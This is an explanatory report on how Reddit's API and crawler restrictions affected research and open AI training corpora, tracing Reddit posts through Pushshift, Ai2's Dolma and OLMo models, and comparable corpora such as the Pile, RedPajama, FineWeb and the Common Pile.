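Nobody appears to have counted how many studies the closure prevented or delayed, but there are some figures for earlier research. Baumgartner and colleagues found that more than 100 peer-reviewed papers had used Pushshift data by late 2019. A review listed in the *Discussion Guide and Transcript* of PRIM&R, an American research-ethics organization, covered 727 manuscripts that used Reddit data from any source between 2010 and 2020.

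Counting the papers published since 2023 would not settle how the policy change affected research. Papers often appear years after researchers collect the data, and abandoned projects produce none. Many researchers could also keep using the old dumps, so the number of papers might not fall even as their data grew older.

In a 2026 paper, for example, Rawa and Sienkiewicz used 1,261,952 posts from 40 subreddits about COVID-19 to study whether false news spreads more when people face too much information. About half of the posts dated from 2020. They found a significant correlation across the whole collection, but the results for individual subreddits were ambiguous. They could not have collected these posts through Reddit's API six years after the pandemic began.

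They also state that Pushshift's dataset was created because of the 2023 restrictions, although it is about eight years older. The mistake doesn't affect their results, but it is easy to make when people get the files from a torrent rather than from the organization that collected them.

Researchers can continue this kind of work indefinitely on events before 2023. It is less useful for questions about the present, such as how Reddit's users have responded to AI-written posts. Researchers need new data for those questions, and their main free source is about to close.

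### What the end of the public API means for researchers

Reddit plans to close public access to its API in March 2027. After that, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), researchers will have to build on Reddit's developer platform, Devvit, or hold an agreement with the company. Reddit stopped taking new requests for public access on 31 October 2026.

Baker and Kadiyala published their software in July 2026 as a replacement for Pushshift that complied with Reddit's policies. It depends on the public API, so teams will be able to run it for only about eight months after its publication unless they reach an agreement with Reddit. Independent archives that collect through the API face the same deadline. They could keep the posts they already have, but their records would stop in 2027, much as Pushshift's public dumps did in 2023.

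Reddit for Researchers could fill some of the gap, but it would need to serve far more than dozens of people. Researchers would also need Reddit's approval to study Reddit, including its moderation and treatment of users. With Pushshift, they could begin such a study without telling the company.

European universities may have another option. Under EU copyright law, a platform may restrict research copying only as far as needed to protect the security and integrity of its systems. Oh and colleagues think a rate limit could meet this test, but a blanket ban on automated access probably could not. If they are right, a university could lawfully scrape Reddit's pages after the API closes, though it would still have to comply with data protection law and get past any technical barriers Reddit had put up.

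## Dolma and the later corpora of the Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, used Pushshift's files to build Dolma, an open corpus of English text, and trained its OLMo language models on it. Anyone can download the models' data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can follow one set of copied Reddit posts through several generations of models, which they cannot do with the data behind commercial models such as GPT-4.

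*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about three trillion tokens, which Ai2 selected from some 200 terabytes of raw text. Web pages from Common Crawl supply 81% of the tokens and code 13%. Reddit is the third-largest source, ahead of academic papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia.

Ai2 wanted researchers to be able to study the kind of data that commercial developers use but seldom describe, so it followed known recipes as closely as it could. It made some exceptions for legal reasons. For example, it left out Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that Meta had used for LLaMA, because of lawsuits over it. It kept Reddit posts, although these are also copyrighted and Reddit had objected to unlicensed training. Soldaini and colleagues defend their sources partly on the ground that all were publicly available and other developers were already training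 on them.

### What Ai2 copied

Ai2 downloaded 422 monthly dumps from Pushshift, 214 of submissions and 208 of comments. Both series end in March 2023, so the submissions start in June 2005 and the comments in December 2005. This explains why the paper's main text dates the posts from December 2005, while its datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, dates them from June 2005.

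Ai2 had most of the Reddit files by the end of March 2023 and downloaded the last ones in May, around the time Reddit cut off Pushshift. It published Dolma after the new Data API Terms took effect on 19 June, because it did not download another part of the corpus, a collection of academic papers, until 30 June.

The finished Reddit part contains 377 million documents and takes up 339 gigabytes. The Dolma paper gives its length as 89 billion tokens in a table and 80 billion in the text. The datasheet doesn't explain the difference, but *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists 80 billion tokens for the same document count and size. That count uses the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) of GPT-NeoX, an open model, while the table in the Dolma paper uses LLaMA's. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it usually needs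 fewer tokens for the same English text.

Reddit accounts for 2.9% of the tokens by LLaMA's tokenizer (89 of 3,059 billion) and 3.0% by GPT-NeoX's (80 of 2,668 billion). It makes up a larger share of the documents, 8.6%, because its posts average about 190 words, compared with more than 500 for the web pages.

The paper describes this part as derived from 378 million posts. That must be roughly the number left after filtering rather than the number Ai2 started with, because Pushshift's dumps already held 6.25 billion posts by April 2019. The dumps grew for another four years, so Ai2 kept less than 6% of the posts it downloaded.

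### Separate posts instead of threads

A language model trains on a sequence of text, but a Reddit thread is a tree, so Ai2 had to decide how to turn one into the other. It compared three formats:

- **Atomic content:** every submission and every comment is a document of its own, with nothing to connect it to its thread.
- **Partial threads:** a chain of comments becomes a dialogue between users, up to a maximum depth, and submissions remain separate.
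- **Full threads:** a submission and all its comments form one document, with indentation like that of computer code to mark who is replying to whom.

Ai2 trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each format, for at most 150 billion tokens because full training would have cost too much. It then compared the models' scores on standard tests. In one of these, HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The model trained on separate posts did best.

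Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of the threads hurt performance, and that assembling dialogues also brought in short and repetitive comments. They did not test either explanation. The tests were also multiple-choice, which may not measure how well a model follows a conversation. A developer building a chatbot might have gotten a different result.

When Meta trained OPT in 2022, it dealt with the same problem by keeping only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which reportedly cut the data by 66%.

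Ai2's choice meant discarding the links between comments and their replies, which had made API data so valuable to dialogue researchers. Dolma's metadata still names each post's subreddit and thread, but the model is trained only on isolated posts. For this purpose, Pushshift's dumps were better than crawled pages mainly because they were clean, nearly complete and labelled with scores.

### The filters

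Ai2 adapted its filters from PolyAI's 2019 pipeline for Reddit conversations. According to the paper's main text, it removed:

- posts that a language classifier gave less than a 50% score for English;
- comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000;
- comments with a score below 3, counting upvotes minus downvotes;
- posts that their authors had deleted, that moderators had removed, or that their authors had marked as "over 18";
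- everything from 26,123 subreddits that were banned or had a lot of adult content;
- posts containing an email address, a phone number or an IP address;
- exact copies of other posts.

The length limits changed the material most. PolyAI wanted conversation and discarded replies longer than 128 characters, whereas Ai2 discarded comments shorter than 500, so no reply in PolyAI's dataset could have entered Dolma. Dolma lacks most of Reddit's everyday chat, as well as submissions that consist of a link and a title, because Reddit limits titles to 300 characters. The remaining text is mostly longer explanations, stories and arguments. Ai2 set a lower minimum for submissions than for comments because the submissions its researchers read seemed better.

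Soldaini and colleagues justify the minimum score by citing research that links low scores to comments deep in a thread and to emotionally charged exchanges. They also cite WebText as a precedent, though OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for that corpus, while Ai2 used them to choose the comments themselves.

Ai2 compiled the list of 26,123 subreddits from several sources that tracked banned communities, and added every subreddit in which more than 10% of posts had an adult-content tag. A subreddit could lose all its posts even if most of them had no such tag.

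Its filters also included two classifiers, one for hateful and one for obscene language, trained on forum comments that people had labelled. Such classifiers often mistake dialect for abuse, so Ai2 ran a check on unfiltered comments from subreddits about particular countries. The share of comments flagged as toxic differed by less than 5% between any two places. The check is rough because it assumes that people in a country's subreddit live there and that all these subreddits are equally toxic.

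Individual users have limited protection. Ai2 could not filter out posts that users deleted after Pushshift had copied them. Ai2 also searched for personal data using fixed patterns, because more sophisticated detectors would have been too slow for a corpus of this size. These patterns can match an email address but not a sentence in which someone gives their name, employer and illness.

The datasheet describes several of these steps differently. It gives a minimum of 500 characters for submissions as well as comments. It also describes Ai2 as masking personal data instead of removing the whole post, and as looking for duplicate paragraphs instead of duplicate posts. The datasheet may describe another version of Dolma, since the corpus went through several. The difference in how personal data was handled matters most to Reddit users, because masking a phone number leaves the rest of the post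 in the corpus. Researchers can check what Ai2 did in its published processing code.

### What Reddit text contributed

Ai2 tested whether Dolma's variety of sources helped a model predict many kinds of writing. It trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from each of six open corpora and compared their perplexity on Paloma, a benchmark with text from hundreds of sources. Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. Paloma gives small sources the same weight as large ones, so a model can't do well by predicting only ordinary web pages.

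The models trained on Dolma and The Pile did about equally well, and the one trained on RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data, came fairly close. The models trained on the three corpora made only from web crawls did worse. Soldaini and colleagues conclude that it is important to include varied material from outside the web.

This is weak evidence for the value of Reddit posts in particular. The Pile did well, and it includes pages linked from Reddit but no collection of Reddit posts. Dolma also differs from RedPajama in other ways, such as its larger collection of academic papers. The benchmark favours a corpus that contains Reddit posts, since its sources include subreddits such as r/depression.

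Ai2 also tested four mixtures of Dolma's sources, with different proportions of web pages, code, reference works and books. All four left out Reddit because its data "was not ready at the time". A model trained on a mixture with 4.9% reference material, mostly academic papers, predicted the text of papers nearly as well as one trained on a mixture with 24.2%. If the same is true of forum text, a share of 3% could be enough to teach a model how people write on Reddit, and adding much more would help little.

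One later Ai2 experiment does isolate Reddit. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 corpora, including Dolma 1.7 with and without its Reddit part. They trained each of 14 model sizes, up to a billion parameters, three times from different random starting points. The largest models were trained on 100 billion tokens. Every other setting stayed the same, so a consistent difference between models trained on the two versions of Dolma would come from the Reddit posts or from the text that replaced them.

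The experiment mainly tested how well small models predict which corpus will work best for a larger one. A small benefit from Reddit would also be hard to detect, because scores on most tests had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points between runs on the same corpus, and removing Reddit changes only a few percent of the tokens. Ai2 released the models and their scores, so other researchers can compare the versions with and without Reddit on their own tests.

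Ai2 got clearer evidence about the value of Reddit posts when it developed OLMoE, a model that uses only about a fifth of its parameters for each token. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report no consistent gains from adding Reddit posts and FLAN, a collection of written tasks with answers, to a newer training mix. That mix already contained far more carefully filtered web text than Dolma, so the result doesn't show that Reddit posts were useless in Dolma. It does suggest that a developer with enough good web text can do without them, at least for the abilities that standard tests measure.

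### Terms, licence and removal requests

Ai2 acknowledges in the datasheet that the dumps are now available only as unofficial copies, if at all. Its legal position is that the dumps "inherit" the API terms in force when they were collected, which it dates to March 2023. Those terms had no explicit rule about machine learning, so the restrictions that took effect in June would not apply.

The argument has some force, since nobody had to accept Reddit's terms to download the dumps. But the datasheet's source for the claim that the dumps inherit Reddit's terms is a comment on Pushshift's subreddit, not a contract. The datasheet also describes the posts as acquired through a public API in accordance with its terms of service, but Pushshift collected them, and Reddit accused Pushshift of breaking the rules. Even if Ai2 is right about the contract, that doesn't settle the question of copyright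 for the people who wrote the posts.

Soldaini and colleagues call copyright law on training language models "largely undetermined". They note that some American legal scholars think training may be fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. Ai2 consulted lawyers and an ethics committee with outside members. It did not ask Reddit's users for consent, which according to the datasheet was in line with the practice of similar projects.

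Ai2 released Dolma under ODC-By, a licence that lets anyone copy, change and use a database, including commercially, if they credit its source. The licence covers Ai2's rights in the collection, not the rights in each item. Ai2 could not license the Reddit posts because it doesn't own them and had no permission from their authors or from Reddit. A company that trains a commercial model on Dolma therefore has Ai2's permission but could still face a claim from someone else.

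According to the datasheet, Ai2 restricts who has access and the licence prohibits discriminatory uses. ODC-By imposes neither restriction, so the datasheet's answers probably refer to an earlier licence.

People can use an online form to request the removal of text by or about them from Dolma. As with Pushshift's dumps, removal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded or models already trained on the text. Users also have to know that their posts are in Dolma, which they can check by searching the files for the identifiers of threads in which they took part.

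The training data of a commercial model is usually not available to search. Researchers have developed methods for guessing whether a model trained on a given text, mainly by measuring how well it predicts the text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these methods on Ai2's models, where the guesses could be checked against the public training data. The best method scored 0.68 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ai2's openness therefore leaves it more exposed to complaints than companies that may have used the same posts without saying so.

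### From OLMo 1 to Olmo 3

Groeneveld and colleagues trained the first OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a two-trillion-token sample of Dolma. If the sample had the same proportions as the whole, it contained about 60 billion tokens of Reddit posts. Dolma 1.7, a smaller revision, still included Reddit, as Magnusson and colleagues confirm in their comparison. Ai2 dropped the posts from its next pretraining mix but later used Reddit text in a different form.

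| Corpus | Training stage | Tokens | Reddit material as a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.6 | Pretraining | 3.06 trillion | 377 million posts |
| Dolma 1.7 | Pretraining | 2.3 trillion | Posts kept |
| OLMoE-Mix | Pretraining | 4.06 trillion | None |
| OLMo 2 Mix 1124 | Pretraining | 3.90 trillion | None |
| Dolmino Mix 1124 | Midtraining | 843 billion | None |
| Dolma 3 Mix | Pretraining | 6 trillion | None |
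| Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | Midtraining | 100 billion | 5.9 billion tokens of synthetic data |

The token counts are not exactly comparable, because Ai2 changed tokenizers along the way.

In September 2024, Ai2 dropped Dolma's Reddit posts from the training mix for its OLMoE model. About 95% of the mix came from DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered selection from Common Crawl. Ai2 also reused the academic papers, code and Wikipedia text from Dolma 1.7. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo 2 used the same pretraining data. OLMo-Detect, built by outside researchers, also lists no Reddit source for OLMo 2 in either pretraining or midtraining.

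Ai2 more likely made the change for a technical reason than in response to Reddit's policy. It had just found that adding Reddit posts brought no consistent gains, and it continued to distribute the older corpora that contained them. It also changed its sources often. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) write in *Olmix* that they "repeatedly added, removed, revised, and partitioned datasets" while building Olmo 1 to 3. Legal caution may also have made the decision easier.

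OLMo 2's training data may still have included some Reddit text, because dropping the Pushshift posts did not remove any copies that a crawler had saved. DCLM-Baseline consists of crawled web pages, and the composition table counts them as a single source, so it doesn't show how many came from reddit.com.

OLMo 2's midtraining mix did include posts from another forum, with 1.26 billion tokens of questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where users vote on answers to one another's questions. Ai2 kept only questions with at least 3 votes and answers with at least 5, a filter much like the one it had used for Reddit comments. The data came from a dump dated 30 September 2024, 18 months after the end of the Reddit dumps.

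Ai2 again built a new pretraining corpus for Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, as natural data "from crawled sources", with a large new collection of scientific PDFs. Any Reddit text in it would have come from web pages.

### Reddit To Flashcards

Reddit reappears as a named source in Olmo 3's midtraining, the short stage after pretraining in which Ai2 uses selected data to strengthen particular skills. One dataset for this stage, Reddit To Flashcards, is synthetic. A language model turned Reddit material into questions and answers, and Olmo 3 trained on those instead of the original posts. The skills Ai2 wanted midtraining to improve included answering general-knowledge questions, mathematics and coding.

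The dataset supplies 5.9 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. That is about twice the share that Reddit posts had in Dolma, but less than a tenth as many tokens. The dataset makes up about 0.1% of all the text on which Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 base models. Its influence may be greater than its share of the text, because developers save some of their best material for midtraining.

Ai2 did not need new data from Reddit to make the flashcards. According to the Dolma datasheet, Ai2 had kept the raw data for every source except Common Crawl, so it still had the Pushshift dumps. If Ai2 used those dumps, the flashcards contain nothing that users posted after March 2023, even though Olmo 3 came out in late 2025.

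Rewriting may reduce the copyright problem, because copyright protects how people express facts but not the facts. A flashcard about why bread dough rises could keep a Reddit user's explanation without the user's sentences. But the model that writes the flashcard still has to process a copy of the post, and some of the wording may survive. Reddit's contracts are also broader than copyright, since its commercial terms cover products derived from its data as well as the data itself. Whether they bind someone who used the old dumps is as uncertain for flashcards as for the posts.

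Rewriting also makes removal harder. A user can find their post in Dolma by searching for its thread identifier or original wording. They are much less likely to recognize a question that a model wrote from the post, especially if the question draws on several comments.

### Frozen but not withdrawn

Reddit's policy ended Dolma's supply of new Reddit posts but did not remove the old ones. The clearest evidence is that Ai2 released the old posts again in April 2025, two years after Reddit's announcement, when Magnusson and colleagues published all the corpora from their experiment, including versions of Dolma that contain the Reddit posts.

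Ai2 could update its other main sources. Common Crawl kept publishing snapshots, and Stack Exchange's 2024 dump was available for OLMo 2. After Pushshift's public dumps ended, Ai2 had no equivalent source of newer Reddit posts, though it could go on filtering, mixing and rewriting the ones it had.

How much the March 2023 cut-off matters depends on what a developer wants from the posts. A 2014 explanation of compound interest is still useful, but the posts contain nothing about later software, elections or slang. One advantage of the early cut-off is that people wrote almost all of the posts, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. Newer Reddit data would contain more AI-written text, which developers often try to keep out of their training data.

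## Other open corpora, and what missing Reddit text costs a model

Dolma is one of the few open corpora that included Reddit posts as a separate source. Most of the others used Reddit only to choose pages from other websites, or did not use it at all. Comparing these corpora shows which parts of Reddit's contribution developers could replace.

### Corpora built from Reddit's links

OpenAI never released all of WebText, the set of linked pages on which it trained GPT-2, so other groups recreated it. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (2020) published the best-known replica, *OpenWebText*, a 12.9-gigabyte compressed download. According to *Open Web Text Corpus* (2021), the team took every link from a dataset of Reddit submissions, downloaded the pages, kept the English ones, and then removed near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. This left about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes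 of text, almost exactly the size of WebText. The links stop in December 2017.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, extended the links to April 2020 for its corpus, the Pile. OpenAI had required a score of at least 3 on Reddit. EleutherAI required a combined score of at least 3 across all the submissions that linked to a page, so a page could qualify through several low-scoring submissions. This version, OpenWebText2, has 17.1 million documents. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes each one as a web page that EleutherAI scraped from its original site.

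OpenWebText2 makes up 10% of the Pile, after weighting. Reddit users' votes also influenced the selection of another 18%, a sample of Common Crawl. *The Pile* explains that EleutherAI filtered this sample with a classifier it had trained to recognize pages resembling those in OpenWebText2. OpenAI had done much the same for GPT-3, but EleutherAI chose a less strict setting that kept about 24% of the pages. Reddit users' votes therefore helped select 28% of the Pile, although it has no collection of Reddit posts.

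EleutherAI wanted forum conversations, so it scraped 831,198 discussion threads from Hacker News, a technology forum, and added questions and answers from Stack Exchange and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system. It had to download Pushshift's files of Reddit submissions to get the links, but it used them only for that.

These corpora would be hard to bring up to date. EleutherAI's *Dataset Replication* gives full instructions for rebuilding OpenWebText2, and the first step is to download Pushshift's dumps. EleutherAI planned to add later months as Pushshift released them. Now that Pushshift is closed to the public, a developer would have to use unofficial copies of the dumps, or an archive such as Arctic Shift for newer links. The developer would then need to fetch the linked pages, which took EleutherAI several weeks. Some of those pages will have disappeared or moved behind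 a paywall.

The finished corpora are also becoming harder to find. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, marks its copy of EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* as defunct because the source data is unavailable. The Pile has been the target of US copyright takedown notices. Reddit's policy stopped the supply of new links, but it did not cause all the later problems with data already collected.

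### Corpora without a Reddit source

RedPajama, released in 2023, shows that developers could select good web pages without Reddit's votes. For its first version, the team followed Meta's published recipe for LLaMA as closely as possible. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists seven sources totalling 1.2 trillion tokens, none of them Reddit. About 87% of the tokens come from two selections of Common Crawl. To filter the larger one, the team trained a classifier on pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Wikipedia editors' citations thus replaced the Reddit votes used to select pages for GPT-3 and the Pile.

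A three-billion-parameter model trained on RedPajama scored 3 to 5 points higher on a standard set of tests than two similar-sized models trained on the Pile. This shows that a developer could build a small model that was competitive for its time without using Reddit to select pages. It doesn't show whether Wikipedia's references select better pages than Reddit's votes, because the RedPajama model trained on 800 billion tokens and the other two on 420 billion or fewer.

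RedPajama's second version again lets developers select text based partly on Reddit votes. It contains over 100 trillion tokens of raw text from Common Crawl, along with quality measurements for filtering it. One of these measurements comes from a classifier trained partly on OpenWebText, which was selected using Reddit upvotes from before 2018.

FineWeb uses only Common Crawl, so any Reddit posts in it come from reddit.com pages that Common Crawl's crawler saved. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots, plus a smaller selection of educational pages called FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face released FineWeb in April 2024, a few months before Reddit told most crawlers not to access its site. A developer can repeat the procedure on newer snapshots, but they would add few recent Reddit threads, if any. The old threads would remain in the earlier snapshots.

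The Common Pile goes furthest in doing without Reddit. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Reddit posts do not qualify, because their authors license them to Reddit and not to the public. Stack Exchange's users publish under a Creative Commons licence, so the corpus includes their questions and answers, along with discussions from the programming site GitHub and the Ubuntu chat logs.

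Kandpal and colleagues apply the rule strictly. They left out Hacker News, which the Pile had included, because it has no open licence. They also excluded text written by language models that had trained on unlicensed data, because it is unclear whether a developer can put an open licence on such text. The same standard would exclude Ai2's Reddit To Flashcards.

They then trained two models with seven billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing power, such as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. Those were good open models in 2023 but are far behind the best of 2026, so the result doesn't show that a developer could build a leading model this way. It also doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out Reddit, because the Common Pile leaves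 out most of the rest of the web too.

| Corpus | Reddit material | Text runs to | Rebuilding with current data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Linked pages | December 2017 | Needs new Reddit links and scores |
| OpenWebText2 (in the Pile) | Linked pages | April 2020 | Needs new Reddit links and scores |
| RedPajama, first version | No separate source | Early 2023 | Possible, except for a set of pirated books |
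| FineWeb | Only what the crawler saved | 2024 | Possible, but with few new Reddit pages |
| Common Pile | None | Late 2024 | Possible |

### How much of the web has closed

Reddit was early in restricting AI training, but many other sites followed within a year. The main measurement of this change is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers. It covers about 14,000 web domains that supply text to the open corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. C4, the oldest, is a cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot.

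They drew two samples. The first combined the 2,000 domains that supply the most text to each corpus, for a total of 3,950 after removing overlaps. The second was 10,000 domains chosen at random from the ten million that all three corpora share. For each domain, they retrieved monthly copies of its robots.txt file and terms of service from the Internet Archive, from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one crawler run by the main AI developers or web archives. They used an automatic classifier to sort the terms of service.

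In mid-2023, domains that restricted crawlers supplied about 1% of the tokens in each corpus. By April 2024, they supplied 5% of the tokens in C4 and up to 7% in the others. Restrictions spread much faster among the largest sources, and domains restricting crawlers supplied more than 28% of the tokens in C4's top 2,000 domains. About 45% of all C4's tokens came from sites whose terms of service restricted crawling or AI use, though that estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. In practice, most crawlers ignore terms of service.

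The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer would lose, because a site counts as restricted even if it blocks only one company. Among C4's largest sources, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 26% of the tokens, while those that blocked Common Crawl supplied 13% and those that blocked Meta supplied 4%. The Common Crawl figure matters most to people who build open corpora. Longpre and colleagues suspect that less familiar crawlers were often not blocked because website owners had not heard of them or had not updated their robots.txt files.

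The restricted 5% of C4 is still in the dataset, and anyone can download the text that the crawler saved in 2019. The figure measures permission to crawl, not availability. The restrictions affect new crawls, so, as with Reddit, the old copies survive while the supply of new text shrinks.

News sites, forums and social media led the change, so a crawler that obeys the rules will collect relatively more from shops and organizations' own websites. Reddit's crawler block came a few months after the study ended, so it didn't affect these figures. Longpre and colleagues also point out that website owners often don't hold the copyright in what they publish, especially on forums. A robots.txt file records what the company that runs the site wants, but its users may object to crawling the company allows or be happy with crawling it blocks.

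They forecast that another 2 to 4% of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025, for a total of roughly 7 to 11%. A later count suggests they were about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues checked the sites in FineWeb-Edu in January 2025 and found that those blocking AI crawlers had supplied 8% of its tokens. The two studies used different corpora and lists of crawlers, so the comparison is rough.

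### Training without the sites that opted out

Fan and colleagues then measured how losing that 8% affects a model. They trained one model on the original FineWeb-Edu corpus and another on a version without the sites that had opted out. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8%, a difference too small to matter. The restricted model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests, the unrestricted model leads by an average of 0.3 points, which is also negligible.

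Fan and colleagues next removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out. This removed about 4% more of the tokens, but the average barely changed, to 42.6%. They attribute this to blogs and other sites copying news articles or reporting the same facts. They found that about three quarters of the documents with long word-for-word matches to *New York Times* articles remained after they removed the opted-out sites.

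The restrictions hurt specialized knowledge more. The restricted model was worse at answering questions about facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at resisting deliberately misleading claims. The effect was clearest in medicine. The researchers took a restricted model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter version of the experiment, including them lowered the first score slightly and raised the second by only 0.6 points, so the evidence for a medical gap depends mostly on the longer run.

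The experiment is only limited evidence that a model can do without Reddit too. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational pages, so its filter had probably removed most chatty threads before the experiment began. The opted-out sites that Fan and colleagues single out are mainly news, medical and scientific ones. The scientific group includes two question-and-answer sites, Stack Exchange and Math Help Forum, but also publishers such as Elsevier. Restoring the whole group to the longer-trained model left its score on a science test unchanged at 90.0%.

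Forum posts may also be harder to replace than news. Fan and colleagues looked for copies of Stack Exchange text on the sites that remained and found mostly material that its users had quoted from elsewhere, such as a poem by Edgar Allan Poe. Other sites had seldom republished the users' own words. If the same is true of Reddit, the advice in a missing thread about repairing an old dishwasher is less likely to appear on another page than the contents of a missing newspaper article.

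The tests, too, favour the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and encyclopedias. Longpre and colleagues compared web text with a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Users asked for creative writing, such as stories and role-play, in more than 30% of the conversations, while fewer than 1% concerned news. These users may not be typical, since they reached ChatGPT through a website for AI developers. Even so, multiple-choice science questions are a poor measure of whether a model can write a convincing argument between two flatmates, which is where one would expect Reddit posts to help.

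Ai2's OLMoE experiment is better evidence about Reddit in particular. It found no consistent gain from adding Reddit posts and a set of written tasks, which is in line with the Swiss result, but it too relied mainly on standard tests.

None of these experiments measures how much stale forum text harms a model. To measure that, researchers would have to train a model on Reddit posts that end in March 2023 and other data that continues past that date, then ask it about things people have discussed since. Fan and colleagues came closest. They asked questions about facts that change over time and found that removing news sites from the training data did no harm. But their corpus still had up-to-date text from other sources. A model could learn from those that a new phone exists and what it costs, but perhaps not what its owners complain about after six months.

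### Huffman's claim that language models need Reddit

In 2026, Huffman told a Fast Company conference that language models "would not exist as we know them" without Reddit. Search Engine Journal's *Reddit CEO Says LLMs ‘Would Not Exist’ Without Reddit Data* also quotes him calling the site "one of the single largest sources of training data". He had an interest in saying so, since he told the same audience that Reddit was "open for business" for new data deals.

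GPT-2 best supports his case, because Reddit users had in effect chosen all its training text. Their votes also helped select text for GPT-3 and the Pile, and OpenAI used their posts to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Huffman's other reason was that much of what the models repeat is "the human conversation on Reddit". But GPT-2 learned mainly from pages that people had written elsewhere, and developers such as DeepMind and Meta soon found ways to select pages without Reddit. Large language models would very probably exist without Reddit, though Huffman's phrase "as we know them" is too vague for anyone to prove him wrong.

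His statement about size is more plausible. Reddit was the third-largest source in Dolma but supplied only about 3% of the tokens. Longpre and colleagues estimate that all social media and forums together make up about 5% of C4, with a margin of error almost as large as the estimate. Because C4 draws on nearly 16 million domains, a site can be among the largest sources and still provide a small share of the text, so Reddit's rank doesn't make it indispensable.

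The evidence from open models therefore counts against the strong version of Huffman's claim. A developer can leave out Reddit posts and lose little or nothing on standard tests, at least with models of a few billion parameters. Whether this holds for the largest commercial models is unknown. Google and OpenAI have had licensed access to Reddit since 2024, and they may use the posts for purposes the open experiments did not test, such as teaching a chatbot to give personal advice. They pay for this access, which suggests they find the data useful, but the licences cover more than training.

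Huffman added that Reddit was "the most cited platform across all models", and credited the finding to Profound, a firm that tracks which sources AI products cite. Even if Profound is right, citations are poor evidence about training because they mostly measure which pages a chatbot's search system finds and displays. A chatbot with web search can look up a Reddit thread and link to it whether or not the thread was in its training data. Answers based on training usually have no links, because developers can't reliably trace an answer back to the documents behind it.

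AI companies may also use separate crawlers for training and for live answers. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI collects training data with GPTBot and fetches pages for live answers with ChatGPT-User. A website that blocks GPTBot but allows ChatGPT-User can refuse training and still appear in answers with a link.

Huffman treated training and citation as one issue, but Reddit has far more control over live answers than over training. Developers can keep training on posts copied before March 2023 for as long as they have the files. To answer from Reddit when someone asks which of this month's phones has the best battery, a chatbot needs threads from the past few weeks, and its maker has to get them from Reddit or from someone who can still collect them.

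## Crawler blocks, closed feeds and logins since 2024

The Data API Terms of 2023 bound only the developers who used the API. A company that did not want to accept those terms could crawl Reddit's public pages instead, without opening an account or agreeing to anything.

Some companies openly defended scraping Reddit. According to Laptop Mag's *Reddit just disappeared from most search engines*, a Reddit administrator complained in 2024 of "obviously commercial entities who scrape Reddit and argue that they are not bound" by its terms. The companies' argument had some merit, since Reddit's ban on scraping may not bind someone who has only opened a page.

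Reddit has been trying to close this gap ever since. It first published its objections, then blocked crawlers and archives, and now plans to make most readers log in. These measures have also affected many people who had nothing to do with AI training.

### The Public Content Policy

On 9 May 2024, Reddit published its first Public Content Policy, which covers what other organizations may do with posts that anyone can read. It already had a privacy policy for users' personal information and a content policy for what users may post. Data Phoenix reported that Reddit added the new policy because businesses were collecting public posts in bulk, either without authorization or by misusing the access they had.

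Huffman said that commercial users should pay for data under "bespoke" arrangements, which he compared to corporate mergers, according to Axios. He told a press briefing covered by BNN Bloomberg (2024) that even paying companies are not allowed to use the posts to identify users, target advertisements or build a competitor to Reddit. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* lists further bans on background checks, facial recognition and government surveillance. Reddit also promised never to license private messages or users' email addresses.

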